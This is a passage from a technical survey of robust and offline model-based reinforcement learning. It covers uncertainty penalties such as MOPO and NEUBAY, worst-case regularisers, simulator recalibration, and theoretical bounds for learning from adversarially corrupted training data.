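MOPO averages 70.3 on the version of the D4RL data sets that recent papers use. MOBILE, a penalised method from 2023, averages 80.0, and VIPO, a conservative method from 2025, averages 83.6. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures, along with an average of 80.1 for its own method, NEUBAY, which uses no penalty.

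NEUBAY trains 100 models and picks one at random for each rollout. Its policy has a memory, so it can learn during a run which model fits best. This helps when the data leave out a good action. In a small example, the data cover only one of two slot-machine arms, and that arm pays out half the time. A heavily penalised agent never tries the other arm, while NEUBAY's approach tries it briefly and keeps using it if it pays more.

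NEUBAY still uses disagreement between the models, but to decide when to end a rollout. It stops a rollout when the disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the recorded data. In most tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts run for at least 64 to 512 steps. Stopping at the 90th percentile instead reduces the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5.

MBPO's experiments favoured short rollouts, but the agent in those experiments could keep collecting real data. Offline, the learned value at the end of a rollout may be badly overestimated, and no new data corrects it. At γ = 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. Longer rollouts therefore reduce the effect of the overestimate, but they also let model errors build up over more steps.

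Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different weights to NEUBAY. They scaled the disagreement so that it averaged 1 over each data set.

| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit hand (3 tasks) | AntMaze (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
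| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The comparison somewhat favours a weight of 0, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without a penalty. Results on individual data sets can also differ greatly from the averages. On one Hopper data set, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Conservative methods also lead on other benchmarks. The best conservative method averages 73.3 on NeoRL, and the best model-based one averages 64.9 across all six AntMaze tasks, compared with 28.8 for NEUBAY.

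Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each data set by running the policies in the true environment, which they note is common practice. Someone with only recorded data can't do that, so published scores may overstate how well these methods would perform offline.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its penalty on an energy-based error estimate and reports better results than MOPO and MOBILE on D4RL. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that single-step penalties ignore how uncertainty about the whole transition kernel affects long-term reward.

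*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested a MOPO-style penalty on a simulated legged robot. A heavier penalty narrowed the gap between the learned model's predicted reward and the reward in the simulator, but also lowered the predicted reward.

### When a worst case is a regulariser

A regulariser is a term added to a training objective to favour some policies over others. When rewards are uncertain, optimising for the worst case can be exactly equivalent to adding a regulariser, a link that Derman and co-authors studied in 2021. Suppose the kernel is known and the reward at each state-action pair can be wrong by up to λu(s,a), independently of the others. The worst-case reward is then R − λu. MOPO's objective is therefore an exact robust value for uncertain rewards, but only a lower bound for uncertain transitions.

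If the reward errors of different actions are linked, the worst case depends on how the policy mixes them. Suppose the errors in a state form a vector of Euclidean length at most α. The lowest expected reward is then

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)R(s,a) - \alpha\sqrt{\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2}.$$

The square root is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and smaller for one that mixes actions, so protecting against reward errors favours policies that act randomly. For a machine that never fails, with α = 0.5, always running fast guarantees a reward of 0.5 per step, while running fast 84% of the time guarantees 0.508.

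When transitions are uncertain, the regulariser depends on the value function. In a TV ball of radius δ, the adversary reduces the value of an action by γδ·span(V), provided the best next state has probability at least δ. The span depends on the policy and on all later worst cases, so the planner must recompute the penalty as V changes. For fast mode with δ = 0.05, the recomputed penalty gives the exact robust value of 6.90, whereas the fixed penalty gave 5.5.

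If the best next state has probability less than δ, the formula removes more value than any adversary could. The resulting update may also stop being a contraction. The condition γ(1+2δ) < 1 is enough to prevent this, but at γ = 0.99 it allows only values of δ below about 0.005. The exact worst case avoids the problem because it never makes a probability negative.

Other regularisers protect against different errors. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) penalise policies that react strongly to false observations, so the paper's bounds don't cover errors in the environment model.

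### Improving the simulator instead

MOPO steers a policy away from model errors. Dann and colleagues search for the same errors in order to remove them. Their objective is a game in which one player picks a simulator and the other picks the policy whose value the simulator predicts worst:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_\pi\;\big|V^\pi_{P'}-V^\pi_{\hat P}\big|.$$

By the exact identity, finding the worst policy is a reinforcement-learning problem with the one-step errors as rewards. In the machine example, the worst policy is to run the machine fast, because the model makes no errors in slow mode. Dann and colleagues use a learned critic to estimate the one-step errors and decide where to collect new data. They report that policies trained only in the improved simulators came close to the best performance in the true environment.

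This method works only if the policy is allowed to try the actions in question. Data from slow mode, for example, cannot show that fast mode is safe. A penalty can make the lack of data worse, because the policy avoids uncertain actions and so never collects the data that would reduce the penalty.

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for an operator with many similar units, such as vending machines. The operator can keep the original policy, recalibrate the simulator from that policy's data, explore with all units, or experiment with a random sample for a limited time. If the environment hasn't changed since the original calibration, none of the alternatives improves on the original policy. If an unused action keeps getting better, the total loss from ignoring it grows with the square of the time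 horizon.

Suppose an operator runs 100 machines in slow mode because fast mode used to destroy any machine that ran in it. A repair may have made fast mode completely safe. If the repair failed, a machine that tries fast mode earns 1 instead of 6, so testing one machine loses 5 and testing all 100 loses 500. If the repair worked, testing one machine reveals this, and each of the other 99 gains 3.6 by switching to fast mode one step later.

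Parikh and colleagues limit the cost of such trials with a budget they calculate in the recalibrated simulator. In their vending-machine simulations, when stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, recalibrating from ordinary data did best if the shift was hidden. When the shift reached many machines, experiments did best in most scenarios, although one exploration method did better when demand shifted most slowly.

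## What changes when the training data are contaminated instead of the environment?

Recalibrating a simulator from records helps only if the records are accurate. Sensors fail, logging software introduces errors, and people sometimes falsify data. A policy can then perform poorly even if the environment has not changed since the engineers collected the data.

Papers usually use the term "corruption" for false training data, which distinguishes this problem from a contaminated environment. *ORVIT* (2025), a paper on learning policies for changed environments, treats methods for the two problems as not directly comparable.

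### Safe against one, exposed to the other

Filtering out corrupted training data does not protect a policy against a change in the environment. Suppose an operator trains in a plant where fast mode never fails, with a perfect filter that removes every false record, and learns to run fast. If the machine then moves to a plant where fast mode fails with probability 0.1, this policy earns 5.26 instead of 6 at γ = 0.9.

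Now suppose the environment never changes, and fast mode fails with probability 0.2. The operator has 1,000 records. Only 50 come from fast mode, and 10 of those show a failure. Someone changes these 10 failures into successes, which falsifies 1% of the records.

The operator sees 50 fast steps without a failure, so the failure probability is at most 0.058 with 95% confidence. The operator adds 0.01 to allow for errors in the model. The total of 0.068 is below the switching point of 0.074, so the robust plan is to run fast, which earns 3.57 instead of 6. The allowance was too small because all the false records were in fast mode, where they made up 20% of the data.

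### An adversary with a budget of episodes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, define corruption for a learner that collects its own data over K episodes. Their adversary has the following powers:

- It knows the MDP and the learning algorithm, and it sees everything that has happened so far.
- At each step, it sees the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It can then replace the reward and the next state with any others.
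- It can do this in at most εK episodes, but as often as it likes within each of them.

When only the training data are contaminated, the learner's final policy runs in the clean MDP. The adversary here is stronger than in Huber's model, where chance decides which observations are false, because it can choose to corrupt the data when doing so causes the most damage.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within ε/(2(1−γ)) of the optimum, however much data it collects.

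The proof uses two MDPs that differ in one row of the transition matrix. From the starting state, each action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or to a bad state, which gives 0 forever. Action B reaches the good state with probability ½ in both MDPs. Action A reaches it with probability (1−ε)/2 in the first and (1+ε)/2 in the second. B is therefore the right choice in the first MDP and A in the second, and the wrong choice lowers the chance of reaching the good state by ε/2.

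The adversary makes the first MDP look like the second. Whenever the learner tries A, the adversary needs to change the outcome with probability ε. The total number of changes stays within the budget with probability at least ½. The learner then sees the same data in both MDPs, so in one of them it chooses wrongly at least half the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4. (In the published example the good state pays only from the second step, so the exact loss is γ times the stated one. Paying 1 for the move to the good state as well gives the stated constant.)

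### Why is there only one horizon factor?

At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound for data corruption is 0.25, while an environment error of the same size can lower a policy's value by 3.10. Raising γ to 0.99 increases these numbers to 2.5 and 83.2. For small errors, the corruption bound grows with 1/(1−γ) and the environment bound with 1/(1−γ)².

Comparing the two bounds doesn't show that corruption is less harmful, because the corruption bound is a loss that no algorithm can rule out, while the environment bound is the largest loss that an error can cause. The bounds also use different units for error. An environment error of 0.05 applies at every step, but the adversary's budget is a share of episodes.

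To compare them, suppose the adversary wants to hide a failure probability of 0.05 in fast mode, and each training episode stops with probability 0.1 after every step, equivalent to γ = 0.9. The machine then reaches the failed state in 31% of fast-mode episodes, and the adversary has to alter all of them. Since a policy's value is at most 10, an error in 31% of episodes can change it by at most 3.10, which is exactly the machine's loss. The second horizon factor comes from the number of episodes that a small error per step affects.

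If the contamination budget instead limits the fraction ε of single transitions that may be false, the error again includes both factors of 1/(1−γ). Suppose 5% of the fast-mode records show a failure, and up to 5% of all fast-mode records may be false. The value of fast mode is 6.90 if the failures are real and 10 if they are not. More data of the same kind can't show which is true, so any estimate is off by at least 1.55 in one of the two cases. For small ε, this unavoidable error is about γε/(2(1−γ)²).

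### Filtered policy gradient

Zhang and colleagues start from the natural policy gradient, a standard method that repeats two steps. It first runs a batch of episodes and fits a linear regression that predicts action values from features of the state and action. It then raises the probability of actions with high predicted values. False data can affect the policy only through the regression.

If the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the ordinary method already has some protection. The mean squared error of the regression grows in proportion to ε, and the policy's loss grows with the square root of that error, so the loss is of order √ε. For a table of states and actions, and apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

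$$\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^5}}.$$

Here |A| is the number of actions, and κ measures how poorly the starting states used in training cover the states that the best policy visits. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and κ at its ideal value of 1, the bound exceeds the maximum value of 10 unless ε is below 0.0005. The theorem gives the right trend for small ε but no usable guarantee at 1% corruption.

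A single huge false reward can ruin an ordinary regression. The filtered policy gradient (FPG) therefore replaces it with SEVER, a robust regression method from 2019:

1. Fit the regression to all samples in the batch.
2. For each sample, compute the gradient of its squared error, which shows how strongly and in which direction the sample pulls the fit.
3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most, and score each sample by the square of its deviation from the average pull in that direction.
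4. If the average score is below a threshold, keep the fit. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between 0 and the highest score, discard the samples above it, and fit again.

A small group of false samples can shift the fit far only by pulling it strongly in a similar direction, which gives them high scores. The filter may discard some clean samples, but the random cut-off makes it most likely to remove the most extreme samples.

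With this filter, the loss is of order ε^(1/4) even when false rewards are unbounded. The exponent is smaller because SEVER's mean squared error is only guaranteed to be of order √ε. Halving the bound therefore requires cutting ε by a factor of 16. The algorithm's settings don't depend on ε, but the theorem assumes that action values are linear and that the starting states used in training already cover the important states. A version that explores on its own, proved only for bounded corruption, has a much weaker bound of d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much better algorithms could narrow the gap between ε^(1/4) and their lower bound of order ε.

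The experiments tested a neural-network version of FPG on six MuJoCo control tasks, with 1% of episodes corrupted and three random seeds. Rewards in the corrupted episodes were reversed and multiplied by a factor between 1 and 64, chosen separately for each algorithm to do the most damage. TRPO, the standard method FPG builds on, failed completely in all six tasks on the corrupted data. FPG, with or without corruption, did about as well as TRPO did on clean data.

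In a separate demonstration with a factor of 100, the simulated HalfCheetah robot learned to run backwards under TRPO but still learned to run forwards under FPG. On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO tolerated factors of up to 4, which fits the theorem about bounded rewards. FPG's filter caught more of the false data as the factor grew.

These results are far better than the theory guarantees at ε = 0.01, but they cover only one family of corruptions. An adversary that kept its false samples just below the filter's threshold might do more harm. The tests also don't measure robustness to changed physics, because the policies ran in the environment in which they had trained. Zhang and colleagues point out that policies built for changed environments often earn less reward even when the environment hasn't changed, whereas FPG learned as well as the standard method on clean data.

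### Learning from a corrupted stream

In Q-learning, the lowest achievable error depends on ε differently for false rewards than for false next states. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies false rewards under Huber's model. If uncorrupted rewards have standard deviation σ, no method can guarantee an action-value error below order σ√ε/(1−γ).

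The square root appears because genuine rewards may also include rare, large values. Suppose the records show a bonus of 10 in 1% of steps. If the bonus is real, it adds 0.1 to the average reward, with a standard deviation of about 1, which is plausible for a genuine reward. If ε is 0.01, all the bonuses could equally be false. At γ = 0.9, the true value differs by 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 between the two cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

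The problem disappears if uncontaminated rewards have no noise, because every uncontaminated observation of a state-action pair then shows the same reward. The median recovers that reward as long as most observations of that pair are uncontaminated.

The 2025 algorithm estimates each average reward with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values, and rejects implausible estimates. Its error bound is of order √ε/(λ(1−γ)), where λ is the share of steps spent at the least visited pair. With 1,000 pairs, 1/λ is at least 1,000. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, remove this factor by collecting a batch of data before each update of the table, so that every pair has enough samples for a reliable estimate. Their bound on the corruption error is of order

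$$\max\left\{\frac{\varepsilon_S}{(1-\gamma)^2},\;\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}}{1-\gamma}\right\},$$

where ε_S is the probability of a false next state and ε_R that of a false reward. The reward term matches the lower bound. The state term is linear because the values in the table have a known range, which limits how far one false next state can move the average. Its two horizon factors are the ones that the machine with possibly false failures showed to be unavoidable.

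In grid-world simulations, the method's estimates stayed close to the correct values, while those of ordinary Q-learning did not. The simulations used γ = 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of only two steps, so they don't test the dependence on the horizon. The analysis assumes that the learner knows the corruption levels and draws each state independently.

### Learning from corrupted records

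Offline, the adversary can inspect the whole data set before choosing which records to falsify. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that the unavoidable loss is then of order dHε for episodes of H steps. For a table, d is the number of state-action pairs. The least recorded pair has at most a share 1/d of the data, so concentrating the false records there raises their share from ε to as much as dε. With 1,000 pairs, falsifying one record in a thousand can be enough to replace all the data on one pair. In Huber's model the adversary can't deliberately concentrate false records this way, because it doesn't choose when it can act.

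Robust regression achieves a loss linear in ε if the data cover all directions of the feature space well. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, 2023) also obtains a linear corruption term and extends the analysis beyond linear models. If the data cover only the policy to be matched, the offline method of Zhang and colleagues has a loss of order √ε, and it requires the value of ε or a close upper limit on it.

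They prove that some such knowledge is necessary. Suppose one of two slot machines appears in only a fraction ε of the records and pays 1 in all of them, while the other pays 1 half the time. Either the first machine is better, or it never pays and all its records are false. A learner that does well on clean data has to trust the records, so it loses ½ per play in the second case. An online learner could play the first machine more often.

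*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantees to data with more features than records, provided that only a few features matter. The loss is of order √ε with an estimator that is in general too slow to compute, and of order ε^(1/4) with a fast one. Even with the fast estimator, another step of the algorithm has no known efficient solution.

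| Data | Best dependence on ε | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stream with false noisy rewards | √ε (unavoidable) | Maity and Mitra, 2026 |
| Stream with false next states | ε | Maity and Mitra, 2026 |
| Records with full coverage | ε (unavoidable) | Zhang and colleagues, offline method |
| Records that cover one good policy | √ε | Zhang and colleagues, offline method |
| The same, with more features than records | √ε, or ε^(1/4) with the fast estimator | Tran and colleagues |

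The results for streams bound the error in the action values, while those for records bound the policy's loss. A policy that chooses the action with the highest estimated value can lose up to 2/(1−γ) times the error in the estimates, so converting the stream results into bounds on the policy's loss weakens them by another horizon factor.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the offline model to records in which people compare two trajectories, and lets an attacker alter any share ε of them.

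### When the environment bounds apply to corrupted data

Corruption and environment error meet when the learner fits a model. Suppose a state-action pair has n records, and an adversary changes the next state in at most m of them. The observed frequencies then move by at most m/n in TV distance. If the honest frequencies are within r of the true row, the fitted row is within

$$\delta = r + \frac{m}{n}$$

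of it. The learner can use this δ in any of the environment bounds, or as the radius of an uncertainty set.

For example, with 1,000 pairs, 10 possible next states and 1,000 records for each pair, the sampling radius is 0.092. If up to 10 records per pair are false, δ is 0.102. At γ = 0.9, the bound on the transfer loss rises from 9.06 to 9.57. Most of the 9.57 comes from sampling error, which more data would remove. But if 1% of each pair's records stay false, the bound never falls below 1.65, however much data is collected.

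If the adversary can choose the pair, m may be as large as the whole budget. In the example with 50 fast-mode records, m/n is 10/50 = 0.2, and a robust plan with that allowance correctly chooses slow mode. The learner must also limit the effect of false rewards. If it clips every recorded reward to [0,1], m false rewards move the average by at most m/n and add at most m/(n(1−γ)) to the error in a policy's value. Without clipping or a robust average, a single false reward can make the error arbitrarily large. The calculation doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because a false record for one pair can change their predictions for others.

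*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) bounds the loss from fitting a model to corrupted trajectories directly. With total corruption C over T trajectories, the corruption term is of order CH/T divided by a measure of data coverage. The lower bound is the same apart from the factor H.

If the environment may also change after training, the radius must also cover that change, just as it had to cover a simulator's own error. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies a case where the rewards and transitions change in response to each new policy, and a share ε of the data for each following round of training is false. Its method retrains repeatedly and uses a robust average of the gradients to limit the effect of the false data.
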